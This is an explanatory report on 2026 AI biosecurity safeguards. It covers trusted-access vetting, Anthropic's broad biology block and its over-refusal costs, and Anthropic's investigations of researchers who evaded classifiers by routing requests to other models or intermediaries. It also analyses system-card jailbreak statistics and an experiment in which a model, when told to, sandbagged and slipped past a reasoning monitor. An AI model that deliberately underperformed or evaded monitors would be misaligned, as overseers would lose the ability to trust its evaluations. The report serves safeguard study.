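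OpenAI's application form for the general models, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, describes the vetting. OpenAI accepts applications only from organisations. The person applying must have a verifiable identity, a verifiable connection to the organisation and the authority to apply on its behalf. The research must fit the organisation's mission, and OpenAI can ask for more documents before or after approval. The approved uses are broad and include vaccine development, public-health work, computational biology and supervised teaching.

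Much of the form deals with misuse by the organisation's own staff. OpenAI asks applicants to confirm that they have a way for employees to report misconduct, review who has access, run background checks where appropriate, and have named someone to watch for insider threats and oversee use of the programme. Applicants must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

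Access to GPT-Rosalind began more narrowly, with only qualified business customers in the United States admitted when OpenAI launched it in April 2026. They had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit access to approved users in secure systems, as The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports. OpenAI extended the programme to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

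These checks work best against a lone novice, who has no laboratory and no institution to vouch for them. They work less well against the state weapons programmes that Anthropic cites to defend its broad block. A state can employ real biologists who work at a real institute, have a plausible research purpose and could pass an identity check. The insider controls are similarly limited because they rely on an honest employer to supervise a dishonest employee. OpenAI can ask for evidence, but it learns about many of these controls from the applicant's own declaration.

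That leaves monitoring as the main protection once a user has been approved, and a small group is easier to monitor. If verified laboratories held 10,000 conversations a day and a monitor flagged 1% of them, a team would have 100 to read each day. The reviewers could also compare a suspicious question with the work the laboratory had described and been approved to do.

The checks may also exclude people with good reasons to ask. *Same vaccine question, three AI models, different answers* describes a scientist who answered the Nigerian government's call for a vaccine against Lassa fever, a viral disease that had resurged there. The scientist sought guidance from ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and asks what happens when safeguards against biological harm also restrict work meant to prevent disease. A large drug company can easily appoint someone to watch for insider threats, but a small laboratory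 responding to an outbreak may have nobody to spare. Waiting for an application to be approved would also delay its response.

### Was the broad block justified?

Anthropic's best argument is that it had to choose between a crude classifier and no public model. If it was right about Fable 5's abilities, releasing the model with a narrow but untested biology classifier could have caused irreversible harm. A wrongful block is annoying, but the developer can reverse it, as Anthropic did for many users within about two months. Because of the fallback, most people who asked about biology also still got an answer from a capable model.

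This argument depends on how dangerous the model is without its safeguards, and the public has to take much of that on trust. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of how Anthropic assessed a later model's chemical and biological risks, objects that the company relied largely on subjective evidence and disclosed no independent assessment of those risks. Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of that model to examine for other risks. The critique doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerates the danger, and without an independent check, the company could as easily be underestimating it.

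Unutmaz objected less to the particular blocks than to one company deciding "what questions we are allowed to ask". Anthropic's own scientists didn't face the same limits. *Claude accelerates protein design* reports results that Anthropic obtained with Mythos and Opus models while it was blocking life-science research in its most capable public model. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that the company also has a laboratory for physical experiments and plans to run drug programmes. This work gives Anthropic a commercial reason to make its models useful to biologists, but it also means that the company decides when other drug developers can use tools it already has.

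Another objection is that a temporary precaution could become a permanent rule. The June essay *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* describes a scenario in which a regulator requires every new model to meet Fable 5's launch standard. People would then be unable to ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework, and developers might stop improving their models at laboratory science. The August revision weakens this objection in practice because Anthropic abandoned that standard, though a law would have been much slower to change than a classifier.

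The harm from blocking research is as uncertain as the danger. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, no drug fully discovered or designed by AI had passed phase 3 trials, the large late-stage trials of whether a treatment works. Few patients can have missed out on a medicine because Fable 5 was unavailable to biologists for a summer. Years of such blocks could do much more harm if the models become as useful to medicine as Anthropic hopes.

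Later benchmark results give a rough idea of what researchers lose. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. It attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. This small gap is an average over the whole test, so it understates the loss for a scientist whose entire field is on the blocked list.

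Anthropic gives no Fable score for designing proteins that attach to a chosen target. On that test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, ahead of the 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. Designing such proteins is not the same as designing a weapon, and one test can't rank the models across biology, but the result points to a problem with using a weaker model as the fallback. Anthropic sends blocked requests to an Opus model because it can give a malicious user less help. If each new Opus catches up with the Mythos before it, the fallback will need biology safeguards nearly as strong as Fable's.

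## Anthropic's 2026 investigations of biological research on its platform

A classifier checks one conversation at a time, usually without any information about who the user is or what they asked in earlier conversations. Investigators can look at whole accounts. In September 2026, Anthropic published some of its investigators' findings in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. The report covers many kinds of misuse, from espionage to dating scams, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of biological research that could have supported the development of weapons.

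The users were working scientists who had got around Anthropic's ban on use from their countries. They wanted help with ordinary scientific tasks such as grant applications, data analysis and progress reports. Pre-release tests mostly check whether someone can extract instructions for a known weapon, but a scientist with a laboratory and colleagues may never ask for such instructions. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

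All five cases involved models from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families, so they provide no evidence of how well Fable 5's much broader classifier works.

### A blocked request that led to an inquiry

In May 2026, a user asked Claude to help write a grant application for research on a virus that already circulates in people. The project was gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. It concerned how the virus spreads and escapes immunity, and the results could have helped someone make a better vaccine or a more dangerous virus. Anthropic's classifier blocked every related exchange.

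Anthropic's classifier had already worked. The company still investigated because the application, which seemed to come from civilian researchers, listed a military research institute as the site of the work.

The investigators found that such a request would normally have gone through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Many of them were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform used a service with zero data retention, which hid its customers' requests. But the platform's developers also used Claude from accounts outside that service, where they described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's blocks. The developers had arranged for another company's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse.

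The physician Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic doesn't name the other model or say whether it answered. The classifier kept Claude from helping with the application, but outsiders can't tell whether that slowed the research.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks the platform relied on, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days and was developing the platform again under new identities within weeks. Its customers were by then still reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

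After the ban, Claude wrote much of the code that sent biology requests to more permissive models. A biology classifier would probably not catch this, because the work is programming. Claude also helped edit writing from the same virus project, so Anthropic inferred that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal.

The block therefore worked better than the ban. OpenAI's bans on ChatGPT users have the same weakness.

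### A researcher on the weakest models

Also in May, Anthropic found a researcher studying how a dangerous animal virus adapts to mammals. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about designing studies, analysing data, choosing which experiments to do first and writing up the work. The plan was at a very early stage, but it involved engineering a virus with greater pandemic potential. Details in the conversations suggested that the group probably had physical samples.

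All of these exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models and have lighter safeguards. Anthropic says its classifiers confined the researcher to weaker models by blocking this kind of work on stronger ones. When Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the researcher moved to Haiku 4.5 rather than a stronger model. That is consistent with Anthropic's explanation, but a tight budget could also explain it.

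Anthropic estimates that the models gave mainly clerical help and limited uplift. If so, the safeguards reduced the harm without stopping the project, much as a fallback to a weaker model does. Both protections could shrink as the weaker models improve.

### Work that the classifier let through

In the other three cases, the classifier let all or nearly all of the work through. In one, a user got Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The application was for a state-associated laboratory that wanted to study how a family of viruses disables the immune system. The laboratory had high-containment facilities and planned to work with live viruses.

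The proposal focused on weakening a virus, which is partly why the classifier allowed it. But knowing which genes help a virus escape immunity is just as useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that ability.

By August, Opus 5 was also Fable 5's fallback for biology, so the application shows how much expert work a fallback model can do when its own classifier doesn't flag it.

The remaining cases involved toxins, which can harm people but can't spread between them. One researcher catalogued venom components from several groups of animals and built software to optimise them. The stated aim was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the catalogue also covered components that could cause paralysis. Another researcher used Claude to redesign toxins on a computer for a national research programme. This researcher also wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude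 and told it to keep the identity of some of the material vague.

Anthropic says its classifier let both toxin projects through by design. The classifier is meant to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these researchers were experts working on new compounds. A test based on Anthropic's own rules would have marked the classifier's decisions as correct rather than as false negatives, so the company would have learned nothing about the projects from it.

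| Research | Model | What the classifier did | What concerned Anthropic | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application to alter a human virus | Not named | Blocked it | Work planned at a military institute | Banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days |
| Adaptation of an animal virus to mammals | Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 | Confined the user to weak models, according to Anthropic | Pandemic potential and a concealed identity | Banned the user |
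| Grant application on viruses and immunity | Opus 5 | Allowed it | Live viruses and a covert reseller account | Banned the account |
| Venom catalogue | Not named | Largely allowed it, by design | Paralytic components and state support | Banned the account for breaking location rules |
| Toxin redesign | Not named | Largely allowed it, by design | State support and deliberately vague reports | Banned the account for breaking location rules |

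Press coverage blurred these differences. The New York Times ran the story under the headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (Volz). Anthropic did eventually block the users, but in most cases Claude had already helped them.

Anthropic concludes from these cases that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities.

### The 30-day sweep

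Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but an unspecified number had notable dual-use potential. McPhillips's CNN article *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes all 35 as potentially concerning, which Anthropic did not claim.

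The figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say how many users or conversations it searched. It is also probably an undercount, because Anthropic can't search conversations it didn't keep, and many of these users hide their location, which makes it harder to tell which institution they belong to.

Starting a search from institutions has an advantage over starting from flagged messages, which are nearly all false alarms because dangerous requests are so rare. If five of the 35 efforts deserved a closer look, for example, investigators would find one for every seven they examined. But a list of suspect foreign institutions will never lead them to someone misusing the model at a respected university in a permitted country.

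### What conversations and accounts reveal

Stored conversations let Anthropic's investigators connect requests that look harmless on their own. A single request to keep a toxin's name out of a report means little, but it is more suspicious after a series of requests to redesign toxins for a state programme. Investigators also used what the venom researcher had told Claude to learn that the work had state support.

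Account signals are facts about the account itself, such as when someone opened it, where it connects from and which other accounts share its infrastructure. In the Opus 5 case, these signals linked the account to a group that Anthropic had already banned. The investigators also found that the account belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

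Neither kind of evidence proves what the research is for. Account signals may identify a reseller but not the biologist who used it. Conversations show only what the user knows and chooses to mention, and Anthropic notes that scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. Its example is Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

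That history is a good reason not to treat an innocent-looking conversation as proof of innocence. But it also makes suspicion very hard to dispel, because if a sincere vaccine researcher could be working for a weapons programme without knowing it, nothing they type can rule that out.

Under zero data retention, investigators have no stored conversations and must rely on account signals alone. Anthropic could learn about the platform's business from its developers because they also worked outside the zero-retention service. If the developers had used that service for everything, investigators might have had very little evidence.

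### Thirty days of storage

Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for prompts and answers from Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, took effect on 9 June. According to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company deletes them automatically after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation for specific reasons, such as an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers can't change. These controls limit casual snooping, but customers still have to trust Anthropic to apply them and keep the data secure.

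Businesses objected strongly. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements companies had already negotiated, with no way to opt out. Anthropic had predicted that the policy would be unpopular and could seriously hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. They didn't, and in August OpenAI announced a system for monitoring its frontier models without keeping customers' prompts or answers, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

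TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reports that Anthropic gave way in early September and said eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention until its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, was ready. About a week later, the company published the biology cases and argued that it needed to keep data to identify misuse. It was probably right about the investigations, but it had just given up some of its ability to identify misuse in order to keep its customers.

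Anthropic planned to release an early version of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 23 November. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, describes how it works:

1. The customer stores 30 days of prompts and answers with its own cloud provider and holds the encryption keys.
2. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud provider, occasionally scans the stored data for about 15 minutes at a time, looking for signs of sophisticated attacks.
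3. If the software finds a possible problem, the customer gets an alert with details of the conversations and decides how to respond.
4. Anthropic also gets an alert, but it can't read the conversations.

This should work well when a bank wants to know that an employee is misusing the model. According to TechRadar, Anthropic said that many customers want the reviewer to be "one of their own". But if the customer itself is the problem, as with the platform that served the virologists, the system would send the details to the people under suspicion. Anthropic would know only that something had triggered an alert. Without being able to read the activity, it would also find it harder to connect suspicious activity across customers.

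Anthropic lowers this risk by allowing temporary zero retention only for eligible organisations' internal business uses. Its live classifiers and enforcement systems still apply, and it can withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. However, Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that some products built on Claude may offer zero retention to their own eligible business customers. The platform's users kept reaching Claude through intermediaries with zero retention, so Anthropic would need to know how carefully each intermediary checks its customers.

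A larger gap in the 30-day rule is that, as of November 2026, it covered only Mythos and Fable models. All five biology cases involved other models. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic told customers it would not impose a similar requirement on its latest Opus model. A customer with zero retention could therefore draft the same kind of grant application on Opus and leave no conversation to investigate. Opus 5.5 did well at protein design, so the rule doesn't cover every model that can help a biologist.

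Even where the rule applies, 30 days is a short time in biological research. The researcher studying the animal virus used Claude for several weeks very early in the project. If a project ran for a year, investigators could see only the latest month unless something had already caught their attention.

### Whose privacy suffers

Most of the people who lose privacy in these investigations have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's sweep identified about 35 research efforts, of which an unstated number were concerning. Its investigation of one grant application led to an account that carried the messages of more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic doesn't say how many conversations its staff read.

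Scientists may also have more to lose than most users, because they share unpublished ideas with a model. Anthropic writes that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" that could help others prepare for biological threats. It sees these disclosures as an early warning that could support policy changes or, in the most extreme cases, police action. That would be valuable if someone were building a weapon, but an innocent researcher might discover that an American company had told a government about their unfinished work, and might never learn why.

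Anthropic withheld the researchers' identities from the public, citing the danger to them. It shared its findings on the platform with authorities but doesn't say whether those findings included names.

### Was any of this weapons research?

Nobody has established that the research was meant for weapons. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the Times that a military institution doing gain-of-function research was concerning, but that the company did not know whether anyone intended to weaponize it.

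Some experts went further. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes, called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. He wants only trusted researchers to have access to AI tools with this level of biological ability. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the findings were real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to build pathogens.

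Weber and Monarez had both reviewed the report before its release. But Volz doesn't say that either of them saw the conversations the report was based on, and their conclusions are stronger than Anthropic's.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that it wasn't possible to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. He would want to know about each scientist's publications, the institution's affiliations, the source of the funding, and whether other evidence pointed to an active programme in that country. The pathogens are current public-health threats, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. The US military also pays for research on infectious diseases that could endanger its troops.

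The experts also disagree about what the evasion means. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of gain-of-function research, concludes in *Anthropic Park* that the users had "a hidden agenda", because they kept coming back after being blocked. Koblentz accepts that evasion can indicate secrecy, but says it could also come from scientists who want the best tools for their work. Another biosecurity expert, whom Gounder doesn't name, thinks the cases are compatible with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as colleagues in the United States and Europe.

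The more innocent explanation is at least as plausible. Anyone who uses Claude from a blocked country has to get around the block, whether they are designing a weapon or a vaccine, so evasion doesn't make either purpose more likely. The operator's return after the ban isn't strong evidence of a weapons programme, because the operator ran a service for researchers and had an obvious reason to keep it open.

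The instruction to keep progress reports vague is more suggestive, because being in a blocked country doesn't require it. Even so, a scientist might be protecting unpublished work from rivals or following an employer's confidentiality rules.

Anthropic says it banned the accounts in the toxin cases for breaking its location rules, which it could do without proving that the biology was dangerous. A scientist in a permitted country could have asked for the same help without breaking those rules. The bans are evidence that Anthropic could identify users from blocked countries, but only weak evidence that the research itself was a threat.

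Some experts doubted that Claude had made much difference. In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson quotes Marc Eloit, a retired Institut Pasteur virologist, who had seen no example from Anthropic of work that scientists couldn't have done without AI. Eloit still worried that AI would let more people use the methods and could discover new ways to make a virus more dangerous. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, said that current chatbots had not transformed the threat but models specialised in biology might.

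Anthropic similarly says the cases are not evidence that Claude is currently bringing a biological threat closer, although Claude's help ranged from organising documents to speeding up research.

### A report nobody else can check

Anthropic chose the cases and says the examples in its report are notable and novel rather than typical. Five cases chosen this way can show that such research happens on the platform, but not how common it is. The cases also support policies Anthropic recommends, including trusted access, checks on users' institutions and data retention. The company therefore had a reason to choose cases that existing classifiers couldn't handle, although that doesn't make its account untrue.

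Anthropic has good reason to keep the cases secret, because naming a scientist or a laboratory could put people in danger. But this means outsiders can't look up the research, ask the scientists for their side, or judge whether Anthropic summarised the conversations fairly. The company could let independent biosecurity specialists read a sample of the conversations in confidence and publish whether they agree with its summaries. It did something similar in June, when it showed Amazon's jailbreak report to an outside security expert.

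An independent review would also help answer who should make these decisions. Wain-Hobson, summarising a news report in *Science*, quotes a worry that companies like Anthropic can decide a type of research is dangerous and "just shut it down". The virologist Kristian Andersen reportedly saw the work as just basic research. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told WDBO that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI were in an uncomfortable position.

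Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and disclosing them, but stressed that it had done so voluntarily. Gounder added that no US law required Anthropic to build the classifier that caught the first grant application or to tell the public about it. Another developer could find similar research on its platform and not disclose it.

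## What system cards report: GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

A system card is the main place for outsiders to look for evidence that a model's safeguards work. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Each company treats its model as able to help a novice with known biological weapons, but concluded that the model falls short of the company's next threshold. The case for releasing either model therefore depends on its safeguards.

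OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains plenty of evidence but is easy to misread in a hurry, because the refusal and jailbreak scores near the front are for the model alone, without the classifiers that check its answers in ChatGPT. The results for the whole system come much later, in the part on dangerous capabilities.

### Scores for the model alone

OpenAI's main refusal test, the Production Benchmarks, uses conversations that represent difficult examples from real traffic. OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models handled badly, because recent models were scoring near the maximum on its older tests. The score is the share of answers that OpenAI's policies allow. Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every category. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic, since nearly every conversation in the test is hard.

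A separate test measures resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI instructed automated attackers to get past its GPT models, and they wrote a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. One attacker was GPT-Red, which OpenAI also uses to train its models against attacks. The table gives the share of attacks each model refused. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models that OpenAI added to the card on 22 September.

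| Type of attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The jump from 5.8% to 97.3% exaggerates the improvement because the attackers designed the prompts to beat earlier models. Suppose two equally good models each fail a random 10% of attacks. On a test made only of attacks that beat the first model, the first would score 0% and the second about 90%. OpenAI explains in the card that it expected the older models to score low for this reason. *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement OpenAI published two days before the card, omits this explanation when it compares Astra's 91.5% in cybersecurity with the older model's 59%.

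Astra's own score is more informative than the size of the jump, but Astra had trained on attacks written by programs like these and might have learned only to recognise patterns in their attacks. To check this, OpenAI took half the prompts in each category from a held-out attacker, which had written none of the training data. Astra failed 2.7% of the high-risk biology attacks overall, so even if all those failures came from the held-out half, it refused 94.6% of that half. The same calculation gives at least 96.4% for severe biology and 83% for cybersecurity. At least in biology, Astra's resistance clearly extends to an attacker it had not trained against.

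The held-out attacker targeted earlier GPT models, though, whereas a real attacker would study Astra. Someone looking for the easiest target might also try Luna instead, which failed on 26.2% of the high-risk biology attacks, nearly ten times Astra's rate. OpenAI treats Luna, like Astra, as High in biology, so Luna's monitors matter more than Astra's.

### The attacker's budget

Tests with fixed prompts try each prompt only once, but a person can rephrase a request that fails. OpenAI therefore also ran a multi-turn test, in which automated attackers change their approach based on the model's answers. The test scores each answer by how much it would help with the harmful request.

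OpenAI reports the results by attacker budget, the number of attempts an attacker gets. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If the attempts are independent and each has a probability p of succeeding, the chance of passing is (1 − p)^n. For example, if each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the model's chance of passing with a budget of 1,000 attempts is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%.

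| Chance of failure per attempt | Survives 10 attempts | Survives 100 | Survives 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

A model that refuses 99.9% of attacks would probably fail at least once if someone attacked it a thousand times. If its failure rate were a tenth as high, an attacker would need about ten times as many attempts.

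Real attempts are not independent, so a single-attempt score can't reliably predict the result of many attempts. Suppose that one dangerous request in ten has a 1% chance of success per attempt and the other nine never succeed. The average success rate per attempt is still 0.1%. But after 1,000 attempts on each request, only about 10% of the requests would have succeeded at least once, compared with the formula's 63%. An attacker who learns from each failed attempt would do better than the formula predicts. Developers therefore have to run the attempts, as OpenAI did.

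Astra did better than earlier models on this test. OpenAI considers the result promising because these attackers were quite different from those it used in training. The test leaves out the monitors and account reviews that would give OpenAI many chances to notice a thousand attempts from one user. However, the budget measures only how hard it is to find a jailbreak, not to reuse one that somebody has shared.

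### Old jailbreaks and new ones

OpenAI ran its regression tests on the model together with its safeguards. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said the aim was to make sure that "all jailbreaks found from our previous testing periods remain covered". In the card, it reports a narrower result, "no material regressions" on the old jailbreaks it evaluated. It doesn't say how many jailbreaks it evaluated or how large a regression had to be to count as material.

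The more specific results are all about cybersecurity. Neither the old jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them produced a working exploit on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI also searched for new techniques, found further jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and added mitigations. The searches also covered biology, but OpenAI doesn't report what it found there.

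One part of this automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours to run Astra, not counting the computing used by the attackers. Readers can't tell from this large figure how many attacks OpenAI tried, because a long conversation takes more computing than a short one. They also can't compare it with the 3,000 hours that people spent attacking Anthropic's first classifiers. Readers could have estimated a failure rate from the numbers of attempted and successful attacks.

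Four private red-teaming companies also tried to jailbreak Astra. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to unlock help that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI then measured how much a qualifying jailbreak had damaged the model's abilities. Measuring this damage is a sensible way to judge severity, since the jailbreaks that beat Anthropic's classifiers often made Claude's answers much worse. For cybersecurity, OpenAI does this by running ExploitBench on the jailbroken model. It describes no equivalent test for biology.

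OpenAI doesn't report how many people took part in Astra's testing, how long they spent, or how many of their jailbreaks didn't meet the criteria. It gave such figures for GPT-5 in 2025. Astra's result sounds better than GPT-5's, but it is harder to assess without these figures.

### The whole system in biology

The clearest figures for Astra's complete biological safeguards come from SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested ChatGPT agent. SecureBio used BioTIER, a set of requests that includes some it thinks a model should refuse and some that are harmless. According to OpenAI, the safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusals include answers that a panel of models judged to have no substance. Astra allowed 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol.

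Astra gave a real answer to 17.1% of harmful requests, about half its predecessor's 33.8%, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. This may be a reasonable tradeoff.

OpenAI's own figures for the model without its monitors point the same way:

| Type of biology prompt | Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Safe answers | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual use | Safe answers | 91.1% | 97.0% |
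| Harmless | Not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Astra refuses 2.2% of harmless biology prompts, compared with 1.1% for its predecessor. OpenAI calls this a slight regression. OpenAI's launch summary, *Safety overview* (2026), reports that Astra improved both at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals. That may well be true across all subjects, but in biology Astra improved only at handling unsafe requests.

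Astra alone was safe on 99.8% of severe prompts, while the version with safeguards refused 82.9% of SecureBio's prompts. These figures don't show that the safeguards made Astra worse, because the tests use different prompts and different standards for what a model should refuse. Some of the remaining 17.1% may be answers that OpenAI's policy deliberately allows. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio noted that the answers it counts as non-refusals vary widely in risk. The 17.1% is therefore not a rate of dangerous answers, and the card doesn't give the information needed to calculate one.

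Astra keeps the two monitors in series that OpenAI introduced with ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI has added two further protections:

- Activation classifiers look for patterns in the model's internal activity that suggest it is about to write something harmful. In higher-risk uses, they can pause the text before it reaches the user while another check decides whether to block it.
- A stricter version of the model's refusal training can be switched on in high-risk situations. It covers a wider range of dual-use questions, and Astra scored 97.7% for safe answers with it on.

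OpenAI tested the monitors on difficult cases from real traffic, its own investigations and artificial examples. It found that the reasoning monitor performed about as well as GPT-5.5's, so the improvement in biology seems to come mostly from the model's training rather than from that monitor.

OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the layers are less likely to fail on the same requests. The layers could still share weaknesses, however. To find out whether they do, a developer would have to send the same attacks through every layer and count those that more than one layer missed.

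### When a refusal looks like ignorance

Safeguards also interfere with tests of what a model can do. On a virology test, a model that refuses a question gets no marks for it, even if it could have answered correctly. A developer that trains its model to refuse more could therefore see its capability scores fall and wrongly conclude that the model had become less dangerous.

OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions from SecureBio about problems in virology experiments. Human virologists averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI treats a score of 31%, roughly that of an expert at the 80th percentile, as a sign that a model may have reached the High threshold. Astra scored 55.78%, or 63.11% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. Astra would probably have got some of the roughly 24 refused questions right and some wrong, so its real ability lies between the two scores. Both are far above 31%, so the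 way refusals are counted doesn't affect whether Astra passes that mark.

The adjustment moves Astra from below OpenAI's 80% threshold to above it on a 60-question test of practical laboratory know-how. Astra scored 63.33% before the adjustment and 90.00% after it, so it answered 38 questions correctly and refused 16. The first score alone would suggest that Astra was well short of the threshold.

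SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out of the score. On the same 60 questions, its method would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%. The same answers can therefore score 63%, 86% or 90%, depending on the scoring rule. SecureBio's rule would be fair if the refused questions were as hard as the rest, but a model presumably refuses the most sensitive ones, which may be harder.

OpenAI's adjusted score is the most cautious of the three, but it gives only an upper bound. A model that refused every question would score 100%, and a newer model can score higher than its predecessor just because it refuses more. OpenAI warns that some of Astra's scores rose very sharply, which it attributes mostly to safety training.

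Testing a helpful-only model avoids most of this. OpenAI did so for its tests of the Critical threshold, which covers help for experts who want to create new threats. It now uses four tests of biological design and prediction, three of them based on unpublished laboratory data, and Astra fell short on all four. On one test of how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. The version without refusals did no better, which suggests that refusals weren't lowering Astra's score. OpenAI set the thresholds for the three new tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and calls those thresholds preliminary.

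Test scores can also mislead when the test software reveals information about the answers. OpenAI retired one older biology test partly because some unfinished versions of the model had inferred from a variable name in the software how many correct answers each question had.

A more worrying possibility is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had failed on purpose. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate failures. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly. Astra sandbagged here because it was told to, and OpenAI reports no sign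 that it did so on the biology tests. But the finding makes low scores on the Critical tests somewhat less reassuring than they would have been for an earlier model.

### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic (2026) summarises the results for Opus 5.5 under two labels on its Transparency Hub, a page that condenses its system cards. CB-1, the lower of Anthropic's two capability thresholds, covers known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2, the upper one, covers new weapons.

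Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 because it is broadly as capable as earlier models that the company had cautiously placed there. For CB-2, expert judgment mattered more than the automated results. Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had placed below the threshold. Specialists then worked with Opus 5.5 to check for the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 from reaching CB-2, and found that it still had them. It struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it had relied on their abstracts, and made mistakes that users who weren't experts in the subject didn't notice. Anthropic concluded that it could not substitute for a scarce human expert.

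Anthropic calls this work expert red-teaming, but the specialists tested the model's abilities and did not try to defeat its safeguards. The result therefore does not measure how easily someone could jailbreak Opus 5.5.

The conclusion is plausible, but the weaknesses would hinder some teams less than others. A team with one good specialist could catch many of the mistakes and use the model for the rest of the work. Anthropic's margin also seems narrow. In the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reproduced on an unofficial site as *claude fable 5*, the company placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

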